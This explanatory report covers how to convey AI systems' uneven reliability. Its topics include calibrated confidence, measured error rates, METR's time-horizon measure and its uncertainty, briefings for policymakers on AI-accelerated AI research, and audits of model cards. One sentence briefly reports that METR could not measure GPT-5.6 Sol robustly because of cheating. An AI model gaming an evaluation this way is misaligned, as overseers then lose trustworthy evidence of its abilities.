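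Gor and colleagues used 16 systems that different people had built on models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and a score of 90% from one did not mean the same as 90% from another. A single newer model may do better. Still, the law school experiment also found little benefit from probabilities. People who saw them got 47.0% of the questions right, while those who saw only the AI's answers got 48.5%.

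*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, by Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), explains how an AI agent's confidence scores can be right on average and still not help users decide what to check. Agents are AI systems that carry out a series of actions on their own. Suppose an agent reviews code and gives 90% confidence to findings that are right only 55% of the time. A developer could lower the scores until they matched the agent's accuracy on average. But if nearly every finding then got about 70%, whether it was real or spurious, users couldn't tell from the scores which ones to check.

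The researchers tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on customer service and general assistant tasks, and asked each model to rate its confidence after finishing. Recent models' ratings matched their average accuracy noticeably better than earlier models' ratings did. The ratings also generally became better at distinguishing successes from failures on customer service tasks, but not on general assistant tasks, where some of the newest models did worse than earlier ones.

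Rabanser and colleagues warn that these self-assessments may mislead users because they are still often wrong. They propose testing whether reliability estimates based on measured behaviour would help people calibrate their trust better. Until someone runs that experiment, the measured rate is the safer figure to show, because the office at least knows where it came from.

An office can also test how well the assistant's stated confidence predicts usable work. Suppose the assistant had marked 20 of its 40 summaries "high confidence", and 18 of those (90%) were usable, compared with 10 of the other 20 (50%). The manager would then have a reason to treat the two groups differently. But because she tested only 20 high-confidence summaries, their true usable rate could be anywhere from 70% to 97%, so she should test more before she stops checking them.

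### Showing the measured rate beside an answer

A product could show a measured rate in four steps:

1. The office stores the results of its tests, with an instruction for each weak area.
2. When a request arrives, the product checks whether it belongs to one of those areas. A fixed rule is best where one exists, for example that the people invited have different time zones in their calendars.
3. If the request matches, the product shows the rate and the instruction next to the answer, before the user can act on it.
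4. If the request belongs to no tested area, the product says so.

For a meeting with Tokyo, the clerk would see:

> In our tests, 60 of 100 meeting times like this one were wrong. Look up each person's local time before you send the invitation.

Information shown during use is a behaviour description that the product selects automatically. Expressing accuracy as a count matters because any stated accuracy, even 50%, can raise trust. In the lie-detection task of *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018), explaining the 50% as a frequency almost removed this effect.

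In the closest test of such a system, the advice that Mozannar and colleagues displayed beside answers did not significantly improve accuracy on either task. On the exam questions, people who had the advice without the lessons scored 5 points lower than people with no advice and took 6 seconds longer per question, though the drop in score was not statistically significant (p = 0.101 after correction for multiple comparisons). The researchers concluded that onboarding was enough and that advice in this form was not effective. Their program had found the groups automatically, and advice about a weak area that staff recognise at once may work better. An office should try the lessons first and add the display only for tasks too rare for people to remember the lesson.

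### When the product mislabels a request

Where no fixed rule exists, the product has to infer the area from the wording of the request. Suppose it correctly flags 90% of the meetings across time zones and wrongly flags 5% of everything else. In a month, it would flag 18 of the 20 meetings and 12 or 13 of the 250 letters and contracts, so roughly four in ten flags would be on the wrong task.

The rate in the message would then be wrong too. About 11 of the 18 meeting times would contain a mistake, but only about 1 of the other flagged results would, because letters and contracts together have a 10% error rate. That makes 12 mistakes in about 30 flagged results, or 40 in every 100, rather than the 60 stated in the message. The office can avoid this by measuring the success rate on the requests that the product flags.

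The two meetings that the flag misses may do more harm, because staff who are used to seeing a warning on risky meetings are likely to take its absence as a sign that the meeting time is correct. The training should therefore teach people to recognise the weak area without the flag.

### Alert fatigue

People also pay less attention to alerts when they see too many. Rabanser and colleagues describe a trade-off for monitors between raising many false alarms, which erodes users' trust, and letting harmful actions through. They do not measure how quickly people stop paying attention to AI warnings.

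In the office, a warning on every contract summary would appear 50 times a month, and 35 of those summaries would be fine. A warning that always appears is a standing rule, so it would be better to build the check into the work, for instance by requiring staff to enter the notice period from the contract before they can file the summary. Alerts would then appear only in cases that staff would not otherwise recognise as risky.

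Another way to show fewer alerts is to show them only to people whose expectations are wrong. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) tested an assistant that used people's current level of trust to decide whether to give reasons for its answer or reasons against it. Under-reliance fell from 65.1% to 44.4% among people with low trust, and over-reliance fell from 56.4% to 42.4% among people with high trust. But a product has to measure how much someone trusts it, and asking repeatedly would also interrupt them. Guessing from how often people use AI would not work well. Bo and colleagues found that frequent users of language models thought more highly of the advice they received but relied on it no more than others did.

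### Long tasks with no single answer

A flag beside an answer suits a system that gives a single answer. If a clerk asks an agent to prepare for a client's visit, it might translate the client's letter, summarise the contract and send out invitations before she sees anything. A warning on the final message would come too late to stop a wrong invitation.

The rates for separate areas are also a poor guide to how often the agent gets the whole task right. If the three steps succeeded at their usual rates and mistakes were independent, all three would be right in about 27 of 100 visits (0.95 × 0.70 × 0.40). But the agent might notice an earlier mistake or build on it, so the office would have to test complete visits to learn the real figure.

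Even a measured rate for the whole task can describe two very different agents. Rabanser and colleagues run each task several times and calculate

consistency = average of (2*p* − 1)²

where *p* is the share of runs in which the agent succeeds at a given task. Imagine two agents that both succeed 40% of the time. One always succeeds at the same 40 tasks out of 100 and always fails at the rest, so its consistency is 1. The other has a 40% chance at every task, and its consistency is 0.04. A tester can look for what the first agent's failures have in common and write a flag for it. For the second, nothing in the request predicts failure, so the only honest warning covers every task. Consistency was low in all 15 models.

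Rabanser and colleagues suggest that when a task's failures are hard to predict, a person may need to check the work at critical points. In the example, the agent should stop before it sends the invitations and show the clerk each person's local time and the measured error rate. She then has one specific thing to check and can still correct a wrong time. The agent can draft the summary and the translation without stopping, as long as nobody outside the office sees them before she does.

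## Briefing policymakers

An official who reads about an AI assistant may never use it, but she has to decide what a whole agency may do with it, whether some ability has become strong enough to need new rules, and how soon her answer will be out of date. Her needs differ from those of an office manager, who wants to know which results to check.

An error rate that is acceptable in an office can be unacceptable across a population. If a benefits agency used the office's assistant, which gets 95% of letters right, to translate 400,000 letters a year, it would send out 20,000 faulty ones. The average error rate also doesn't show who would receive the faulty letters. If 90% of the letters are in common languages, with an error rate of 2%, and the rest are in rarer languages, with an error rate of 32%, the overall rate is still 5%. But people who use the rarer languages would receive 12,800 of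 the 20,000 faulty letters.

Other decisions depend on whether a system has passed a threshold in one area. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), several AI companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Neither the models' average ability nor their failures at counting objects in pictures mattered to that decision. The office manager uses a result unchecked if it is at least 80% likely to be right, but a small chance of a catastrophe may be enough for an official to act.

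Officials also need to know about trends, because a law that takes two years to pass will apply to systems that nobody has tested yet. Bengio and colleagues call the resulting problem an "evidence dilemma" because governments that act early may lock in measures that don't work, while those that wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm.

### Two misleading briefings from the same results

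Two evaluations from late 2026 show how easily a writer can mislead an official without making a false statement. METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release and judged it substantially better than Fable 5.1 at tasks whose results a program can check. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from the research institute Epoch AI. None met the institute's standard for an employee, not even the two that lead its index of AI capabilities.

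A writer who dwells on the failures could produce this:

> The best AI models still can't do an ordinary researcher's job to an acceptable standard. They lack judgement. For example, one recently told a man who needed to take his car in for repair to walk to the garage.

A writer who dwells on the peaks could produce this:

> The newest model is substantially better than its predecessor, which came out only months ago. The developer says AI may soon double the pace of its own research.

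The first version tends to make officials complacent, and the second tends to alarm them. People in the experiments on AI users tended to form one opinion of the whole system, and an official who does the same will apply that opinion to areas the briefing doesn't mention.

A weak area belongs in the briefing if it would prevent or slow the outcome the official is worried about. An unrelated failure does not help her judge the risk. Bad advice about a car repair, for example, does not make a model less useful to someone planning a cyberattack. If she is asking whether AI could take over AI research, poor judgement about which experiments are worth running is relevant, because a model with that weakness still needs someone to choose them. The writer could say that the model is much better than its predecessor at research tasks that a program can check, but still poor at deciding what to research.

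### How officials respond to evidence

Most experiments on risk communication use members of the public or students, but Eva Vivalt and Aidan Coville studied officials in *How do policymakers update their beliefs?* (2023). They recruited policymakers, practitioners and researchers at workshops run by the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank, and looked at how participants revised their beliefs about development programmes after seeing evaluation results. Participants responded more strongly to good news than to bad, and took too little account of how precise the results were. Vivalt and Coville call these tendencies asymmetric optimism and variance neglect.

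Variance neglect, the tendency to give too little weight to uncertainty, is the more serious problem for a capability profile. An official may give a result from 40 test tasks nearly as much weight as one from 4,000, even with the uncertainty range printed beside it, so the briefing should state whether the range is narrow enough to support the decision. Asymmetric optimism, the tendency to give good news more weight than bad, is harder to apply to AI. Officials may disagree about whether an impressive result is good news, because some want to save money with AI and others fear it, so a writer can't assume they will all err in the same direction.

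*Biased Policy Professionals* (Sheheryar Banuri, Stefan Dercon and Varun Gauri, 2019) reports experiments on staff at the World Bank and Britain's Department for International Development. The staff chose differently between policies when the researchers described the same outcomes as losses instead of gains. In another experiment, the staff read a table of results less accurately when it was about the minimum wage than when the same numbers were about a skin cream, and their mistakes tended to match their political views. A further experiment suggested that discussing a problem with colleagues can reduce some of these biases.

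Neither study tested an AI capability profile, and nobody appears to have run the equivalent experiment with one. Opinions about AI are strong enough that the minimum-wage result could well apply. The writer can take precautions with little effort by giving both the success rate and the failure rate, as for any other reader, and by presenting the briefing at a meeting where officials with different views discuss it, instead of emailing it to each of them.

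### The OECD's levels

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has designed a capability profile for policymakers called the AI Capability Indicators. Its *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities* argues that benchmark scores on their own are unclear to nonexperts, and that even AI researchers can't tell how the scores relate to real work. The indicators therefore describe performance in words, on nine scales with five levels each. The scales cover human abilities such as language, social interaction and creativity, and apply to robots as well as chatbots.

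Level 1 covers problems that AI has already solved, such as finding information with Google Search. At level 5, AI can reproduce every aspect of the human ability. The levels in between are supposed to mark differences in kind, so that an official can see what a system at level 3 can do that one at level 2 can't. Thirty computer scientists, psychologists and assessment experts helped write the scales, and another 25 researchers reviewed them in late 2024.

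The OECD bases each rating on the highest level at which AI performs robustly and reliably. It uses formal tests where they exist, which is mostly at the middle levels and in areas such as language and vision. Elsewhere it relies on competitions, studies of individual systems and expert judgement. Two ratings of 3 can therefore rest on very different evidence, so anyone who quotes them in a briefing should say what kind of evidence supports each one.

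The scales are easy to understand, but the rating rule works poorly for uneven systems. The OECD orders the levels by difficulty and treats a rating as meaning that AI can handle everything up to that level, which is often untrue of uneven systems. If an ability has four parts and AI performs at levels 5, 4, 4 and 2 on them, the rating should be 2, because that is the highest level at which AI can do everything reliably. That rating is sensible for an official who wants to replace people in jobs that need all four parts, but dangerously low for someone worried about misuse of the part at level 5.

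A rating also describes the state of the art, and the OECD warns that any particular system may lack some aspects of a capability. The nine ratings may combine the strengths of many systems, so an official choosing one product can't assume it has them all. Some scales compare AI with average people, and others compare it with experts.

The biggest practical problem is that the ratings can be out of date. The OECD finalised its first ratings in November 2024, nine months before GPT-5 came out, and planned its first update for early 2026. Anyone who quotes a level should give the date of the rating, which can be much earlier than the publication date.

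The same caution applies to measures built on the ratings. The OECD proposes comparing the ratings with the demands of different occupations to estimate which jobs are more exposed to automation. An exposure figure published in 2026 but calculated from the first ratings would describe the AI of two years earlier. Such figures can also change abruptly because the ratings use whole levels. If many jobs need level 4 in language and AI is rated level 3, none of them counts as fully within its reach, but a one-level increase would bring them all within reach at once. The OECD adds that the indicators show where AI could technically perform key tasks and do not predict whether it will replace workers.

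### How the International AI Safety Report describes jaggedness

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes capabilities in sentences instead of levels. Its executive summary has a section headed "Capabilities are improving rapidly but unevenly", so an official who reads only the headings will see that progress is both fast and uneven. Bengio and colleagues define "jagged" when they first use it, to mean that leading systems may excel at some difficult tasks and fail at other, simpler ones.

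Their examples of strengths are writing code, creating realistic images and answering expert-level questions in mathematics and science. They say systems struggle to count the objects in a picture, reason about physical space, and recover from a simple mistake partway through a long task. The last weakness is the most useful for an official to know about, because it limits what an agent can do without supervision. The counting example is easier to picture but may suggest that the remaining problems are trivial.

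The summary gives no success rates for these examples, so a reader can't tell whether systems fail at counting one time in 50 or half the time. For coding, it does report that AI agents can "reliably complete some tasks" that take a human programmer about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. Both "some" and "reliably" need explaining. The half-hour figure resembles METR's 80% time horizon, and Fox's *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* says the report draws on METR's work. If "reliably" means an 80% success rate, one attempt in five fails, which many officials would not call reliable.

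Bengio and colleagues write that by 2030, AI progress could slow or plateau, continue at its current rate, or accelerate sharply if AI speeds up AI research. They also name possible causes of a slowdown, such as a shortage of data or energy. This is a good model for a briefing because officials learn what to watch for. The report came out in February 2026, though, so its examples of weaknesses need checking against newer models before anyone repeats them.

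### What METR's time horizon measures

METR's time horizon is probably the best-known number about AI progress, and people often misread it. *Against the METR graph*, an article in the AI policy publication *Transformer*, notes that researchers, engineers and businesspeople constantly share the chart, often to suggest that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, the length of task at which an AI agent is predicted to succeed half the time. METR measures length by timing skilled people on a collection of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. AI agents then attempt the same tasks, and METR estimates how an agent's success rate falls as the tasks get longer for humans. OpenAI's o3 had a 50% time horizon of about 110 minutes in 2025.

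A time horizon is measured in hours of human work, so it does not show how long an AI can work alone. Zero Shot Press' *The Autonomous Frontier* (2026) makes this mistake when it describes METR's purpose as measuring "how long AI systems could work on their own". According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent with a 12-hour horizon might finish a task that takes a person 12 hours in a fraction of that time, or run for days and fail.

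METR's human timings are also closer to those of a new hire or freelancer than to those of an experienced employee, because METR makes its tasks self-contained and gives people the same instructions as the agents. Someone who knows the code well might need much less time for the same job.

A 50% success rate is an average across tasks, and the rate on individual tasks can be very different. GPT-5 had a 50% time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An official who hears "50%" may wrongly assume that the model would eventually complete any of these tasks if it kept trying.

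### The 50% and 80% versions

METR also publishes an 80% time horizon, which is always shorter. Both come from the same curve:

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

where *p* is the agent's predicted chance of success, *t* is the time the task takes a person, *h* is the 50% horizon and *β* measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half. Setting *p* to 0.8 and solving for *t* gives

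80% horizon = *h* × (1/4)^(1/*β*)

In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had the longest 50% horizon METR had measured, at 11 hours and 59 minutes. Its 80% horizon was only about 1 hour and 10 minutes. Those two figures imply a *β* of about 0.6 and these predicted success rates:

| Time the task takes a person | Predicted success of Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 91% |
| 1 hour 10 minutes | 80% |
| 4 hours | 66% |
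| 12 hours | 50% |
| 24 hours | 40% |

A briefing could accurately give the same model's time horizon as 12 hours, at a 50% success rate, or 70 minutes, at 80%. The 50% figure suits an official who wants to know what is becoming possible, especially where an attacker can try many times and needs to succeed only once. The 80% figure is closer to what an agency needs before it delegates work, but is still too generous for many jobs. In a January 2026 note, one of the measure's main creators at METR wrote that some tasks are worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more. METR can't estimate a 99% horizon, because it would need about 300 highly diverse tasks at each length and almost no scoring errors.

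The table also shows that when the task length doubles, roughly every seven months, the quality of the work does not double with it. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) confuses the two when it reports that, according to METR, AI is "getting twice as good" in that time. If the horizon of Opus 4.6 doubled to 24 hours and *β* stayed the same, its predicted success on a 4-hour task would rise from 66% to 74%, which is a real improvement but far from twice as good.

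Equal proportional increases in time horizon do not represent equal progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI hardly changes between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

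### How uncertain the number is

METR's estimates have wide margins of error, which headlines usually omit. The January note gives Claude Opus 4.5 a 50% horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Its author says he doesn't know whether the true figure is 3.5 hours or 6.5. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster at METR, reports an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6 and writes that she does not take the central figure of 12 hours literally.

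The ranges are wide mainly because there are few long tasks. In January, METR (2026) expanded its collection from 170 tasks to 228, of which 31 take eight hours or more. People had completed only 5 of those 31 under timed conditions, and the times for the rest are estimates.

These intervals leave out some doubts about the analysis itself, which METR examined in a second note in March. It had just corrected a mistake in its calculations that had inflated recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. The note then asked how far other reasonable choices would move the result for Opus 4.6:

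| Analysis | 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| METR's standard method | 11 hours 59 minutes |
| Treating every task under 15 minutes as a success | about 9 hours |
| Correcting for errors in the human times | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Leaving out publicly available tasks | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Leaving out public tasks and correcting the human times | 5 hours 20 minutes |

In the second row, giving the model extra successes lowers its 50% horizon. This happens because models occasionally fail at very easy tasks, and METR's method accounts for those failures by flattening the whole curve, which stretches it further to the right and raises the 50% horizon. Without those failures, the curve is steeper, so the 50% horizon falls by about 3 hours and the 80% horizon almost doubles to more than 2 hours. The two published figures can therefore move in opposite directions when a model improves.

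METR's correction for errors in the human times lowers the horizons, but METR considers it very uncertain. Other corrections raise them. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) accounts for people who tried a task and failed, whom METR leaves out, and this raises horizons by 28% to 47%. An official should conclude that the figure for one model could easily be wrong by a factor of two, and should give no weight to a claim that one model is 20% ahead of another.

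The trend is more solid than the individual horizon estimates. In the same reanalysis, ErnestScribbler's choice of method changed the doubling time by less than 10%. An error that makes every horizon twice as long does not change the growth rate. In METR's January note, the author likewise stands by the long-run trend, a doubling every six or seven months, more than by any model's exact horizon.

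Small differences in the doubling time of AI systems' time horizon matter a great deal for planning. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimates that the horizon has doubled every seven months since 2019, and possibly every four months in 2024. Over the two years it might take to pass a law, the horizon would grow about 11-fold at the first rate and 64-fold at the second, so a briefing should show both projections.

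### Other kinds of work

The horizon applies to software and similar technical tasks. According to the January note, horizons for mathematics were fairly similar, but those for using a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter. An agent that could complete 5-hour programming tasks half the time would therefore complete screen-based tasks of only 3 to 8 minutes at the same rate. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world is about 2 minutes, according to the same note. One number can't describe these differences, so a writer who quotes the software figure has to name the area it covers every time.

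Real software work is also messier than METR's tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts based on METR's measure with data that OpenAI and Google have released on their own staff's use of AI. It cites an estimate that by September 2026 the strongest models could complete 26.7-hour tasks with 80% success. That was 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which implies internal figures of about 12 and 9 minutes.

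The gap is too large to ignore, but part of it comes from the forecast. METR did not measure the 26.7 hours, which other people extrapolated from scores on a different index. When Naam matched the estimates to the models the companies had used, the ratios fell to 33 and 41. Some of the companies' tasks may also be impossible. If 20 of every 100 requests were, even a perfect agent would only just reach 80%. Naam's comparison is good evidence that officials shouldn't read a benchmark horizon as a forecast of what AI will do in an ordinary workplace. It is weaker evidence that METR's measurements are wrong, since METR says its tasks are much cleaner than most real work.

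### METR's view in late 2026

By the spring of 2026, METR's tasks were nearly too short to measure the strongest models. METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives the result as "at least 16 hours", with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, and notes that only 5 of the 228 tasks were that long. In June, METR could not produce a robust figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because of cheating.

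Newsroom America reports that in November METR updated the measure with tasks estimated to take people far longer, and with more open-ended ones. Even with the new tasks, Kinniment and colleagues say the models' capabilities are getting harder to measure. The figures for Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview come from the earlier set of tasks. They help explain the measure, but a briefing on current systems should use the November results and not mix results from the two sets in one chart.

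If an official does need a horizon, a few sentences can prevent most of the misreadings. For Opus 4.6, they could be:

> In tests published in early 2026, the model completed about half of the software tasks that take a skilled newcomer around 12 hours, and about 80% of those that take a little over an hour. The 12-hour figure is rough and could be anywhere from 5 to 66 hours. It does not apply to other kinds of work or measure how long the model can work unsupervised.

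### A half-page briefing

The example below is for an official who has asked whether AI could soon take over AI research. This question matters to governments because AI that builds better AI could make progress much faster. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for this, which Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. The company reaches the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and can plausibly attribute the change to AI. Anthropic told investors in November that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and Cotra believes it already has.

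Her conclusion relies on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which METR had unusually deep access to Anthropic. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and METR says much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

> **Could AI take over AI research? Claude Mythos 5.2, as of 5 December 2026**
>
> AI probably can't take over AI research yet, but it may already be speeding it up a great deal. The evaluator METR thinks it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research. Anthropic, which developed the model, says AI may soon double the company's rate of progress. The model is strongest at research tasks that a program can check, such as training a small AI model faster, and METR judged it a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on these tasks. AI is weaker at work that needs judgement. METR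 asked several models to design new tests, and its staff found none of the tests useful. Fable 5.2, the same model as Mythos 5.2 but with stricter safeguards, did not meet the standard for an employee on real tasks at the research institute Epoch AI. The evidence justifies preparing now but is too weak to give a date. METR made its observations of Mythos 5.2 on 23 September, partly from information that Anthropic supplied, and Anthropic could edit the summary. In a separate study of Anthropic's rate of progress, the company withheld most of the key evidence from publication. We would become more concerned if a model met Epoch AI's standard, if METR's staff began to use tests designed by models, or if Anthropic confirmed that AI had doubled its progress. We would become less concerned if the faster progress came mainly from extra computing power. We will review this briefing in March 2027,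 or sooner if a stronger model comes out.

The briefing leaves out exam scores and the time horizon because neither would change the answer to this question. It also leaves out amusing mistakes. The two weak areas it describes directly limit the feared outcome, and progress in either would be a reason to revise the assessment.

"Unlikely" is the easiest word to misread. METR attaches no probability to it, and the writer should not invent one. An official who would act on a 10% chance but not a 2% chance should ask METR which figure is closer to its view.

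## Checking the documents developers publish

The office manager could test her assistant on her own files, but most people who have to describe an AI system start from the model card or system card its developer has published. Both cover the model's uses, test results, limits and risks, and a system card usually also covers the safeguards around the model. A reviewer has to judge whether the document would lead readers to expect about the right performance in the areas that matter to them.

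### From two pages to three hundred

Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, most of them at Google, proposed in 2019 that developers publish a model card, a document of a page or two, with each model. They wanted developers to state which uses a model was and wasn't meant for, and to break its results down by group and condition instead of giving one average. Their sample card for a program that detects smiles gave separate error rates for older and younger men and women, with confidence intervals. The card is close to a capability profile, although the program had only one task.

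Many developers adopted the format but skipped the section on weaknesses. *What's documented in AI?* (2024) examined about 32,000 cards on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and found that only 17.4% had a completed section on risks and limitations. Developers described training much more often. Missing sections were the main problem, since the ones developers did write were fairly long, averaging 161 words in the top 1,000 cards.

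*AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 Hugging Face cards in more depth. Over 90% covered the model's architecture, the measures used to test it and the computing power it needs. Many mentioned limitations, bias and safety tests, but few gave any detail. The two audits don't show a trend, because the second used a small sample and scored the cards differently. Hugging Face hosts many small projects, so neither audit is good evidence about the largest companies.

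The largest companies' documents are often hard to check because they are so long. Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, published in June 2026, is 319 pages long. A reader may miss a weakness that the developer has fully disclosed. *EvalCards* (2025), which proposes a standard reporting format, treats this as a separate problem of accessibility, in which barriers to finding and interpreting results keep people from making informed comparisons.

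### Tracing a score through five levels

The most thorough recent study of how developers and testers report results is by Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *EVALUATION CARDS*, a separate project from *EvalCards* despite the name. They built a public website that gathers test results from leaderboards, developers and outside evaluators, and attaches each score to a path with up to five levels. Their example is the claim "GPT-5 achieves 0.994 on MATH":

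| Level | What it is | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Family | A group of related tests | MATH |
| Composite | A collection that presents several tests together, if there is one | Artificial Analysis |
| Benchmark | One test with its own questions and scoring | MATH-500 |
| Split | One part of the test | Advanced maths |
| Metric | The scoring rule | Accuracy |

The path shows that GPT-5's score of 99.4% is for one part of one test. Someone who reads only the claim might think the score is for mathematics in general.

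The lower levels matter most for an uneven system, because a weak area can show up there. One record in the collection gives GPT-4o a mean score of 63.4% on a suite of five tests. The model scored 71.3% on one of them, a broad knowledge test called MMLU-Pro, so it averaged about 61% on the other four. The website keeps the mean but marks it as a summary score and leaves it out of its overall comparisons.

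Even with a full label, readers may not be able to tell which number is right. Three organisations reported scores for GPT-5 on MATH-500 that ranged from 84.7% to 98.9%, or from about 15 mistakes in 100 problems to about one.

### What policy staff asked for

Reuel and colleagues interviewed people who use test results at work. The abstract reports 10 interviews, but the methods section reports 12 and the appendix lists 12 participants, so 12 is the better-supported figure. Five participants had policy roles, and three of those five also ran or led evaluations at government agencies. Only the other two, an assistant in the European Union and the head of policy at a nonprofit, worked purely on policy.

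All five said that policy staff need clear takeaways, because they have little time to piece together technical details. All five also asked whether a result had been reported by the developer or by somebody independent. Most cared whether others could repeat the test. Reuel and colleagues sum up that policy readers want to know whether they can trust a claim enough to base a decision on it, and what the caveats are.

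The website therefore shows each record in two views. The research view lists the missing settings and explains why scores might differ, for example because testers used a different temperature (a setting that controls how much a model's answers vary). The summary view, which is the default, describes the same gap in one sentence, "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented." It also briefly notes what each test measures, its main caveat and who it is for.

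This is a sensible way to present one set of facts to two kinds of reader, and it resembles the pair of contract statements for readers with low and high numeracy. But some of the plain wording gives too little information to help. An official who reads "Higher scores rank higher" learns that a higher score is better, but not whether 71% is good enough for her agency.

The participants liked the website, and one said it saved a huge amount of time. But the researchers had recruited them through their own networks, and the participants knew they were talking to the people who built it. The interviewers asked them to think aloud and rate the website from 1 to 10, but did not check whether anyone drew the right conclusion from a summary.

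### What the audit found

By June 2026 the website held about 102,000 results (101,843 in the abstract, 101,955 in the body) for 5,816 models on 635 tests. Three figures from the audit are likely to be quoted often and are easy to misread.

First, 96.5% of results lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. For most tests, the only such settings were the temperature and the maximum answer length. For tests of agents, testers also had to record a plan and the limits they set, but nobody recorded either. Where a developer and an outside evaluator had both reported on the same model and test, the developers' results included, on average, 0% of the basic settings, compared with 16.6% for the outside evaluators' results.

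A missing setting does not make a score wrong, and some recent models don't let users choose a temperature. The gap between developers and outsiders may also come partly from how the results reached the website. Some outside evaluators use testing software whose logs the website can import, whereas a developer's score may come from a web page that gives only the number. The 96.5% figure is good evidence that readers can seldom check a published score from its record, but it doesn't show how many scores would change if someone checked them.

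Documentation for the median test was 10.7% complete, equivalent to three of the checklist's 28 items. Most of the descriptive items, such as a test's purpose and known limits, come from summaries that another program writes from published papers and web pages. Among the tests GPT-5 had taken, documentation was 93% complete for those with a summary and 11% complete for those without one. Because only 211 of all 635 tests had a summary, the median test was bound to be one without. The median therefore reflects how many tests the program has covered more than how well people document their tests.

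Only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of the combinations of a model and a test. Most of these results came from outsiders, and the problem is that nobody had repeated them. Results that came only from the developer were most common on tests of agents, where they made up 15.1%, compared with 0.8% on safety tests.

The website also misses some cases where others repeated a developer's test. It lists GPT-5's score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, as reported only by the developer, but Epoch AI, which created the test, also published its own result.

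Where several organisations had scored the same model in the same way, 94 of 181 sets of scores (51.9%) differed by more than the 5% threshold. This is a strong reason not to rely on a single report, but the figure probably overstates the disagreement. The threshold doesn't account for chance, which can easily produce such a gap on a small test. The software that matches names across sources also makes mistakes. In a check of 200 model names and 200 test names, it identified 98.3% of the models correctly but only 77.4% of the tests. In the most extreme example, one organisation scored Llama 3.2 at 20.9% on MMLU-Pro and another scored it at 61.8%, but Llama 3.2 comes in several sizes, so these may well be scores for different models.

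Reuel and colleagues don't assign grades or a pass mark. They worry that a developer could present complete documentation as proof of a good test, even though a badly designed test can be fully documented. An overall grade would risk confusing people in the same way that graded AI labels did.

### Questions to ask of any card

A reviewer can apply the audit's approach to a single card without the audit's software. The steps below combine that approach with the earlier evidence on baselines, ranges and limitation statements.

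1. Find out which system the results describe. Check the version, the safeguards, the effort setting and the tools, and read the change log if there is one.
2. Look for weak areas that the card names as tasks. "Makes mistakes when a meeting involves more than one time zone" counts, and "may hallucinate" does not.
3. Note where the weak areas appear. A weakness on page 250 will not correct an expectation that the first page created.
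4. Take one prominent score and trace it to a particular test, part of the test and scoring rule. Then look for the number of tasks, the range and a baseline.
5. Find out who ran the test and whether anyone else has repeated it.

A reviewer who is short of time should start with the third step, which takes only a few minutes. Her readers won't find a weak area that matters to them if she can't.

### How three developers' documents compare

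Anthropic's launch post for Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 opens with achievements. According to Anthropic, the model solved two open problems in the physics of black holes and formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. The post's contents list has headings for performance, coding, cybersecurity, science, safety, privacy and availability, but none for limitations.

The order of the system card suits readers who want to know whether the model is dangerous. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews the card in order, starting with a summary of the training. It then covers the tests for catastrophic risks, including biological threats and METR's assessment, followed by cybersecurity, safeguards and the safety of agents. An office that wants to know whether the model can run a small business would have to read much further. The results for Vending-Bench, a simulated vending-machine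 business, are in section 8.17.6 of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

That card also shows why a reviewer should read the change log. Two days after publication, Anthropic corrected charts that had labelled Fable as Mythos, and corrected the effort setting reported as Fable 5's best on Vending-Bench from "max" to "high". The executive summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next version, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, makes such a mix-up less likely by explaining at the outset that the two are one model with different safeguards. It also begins with strengths, such as coding and scientific reasoning.

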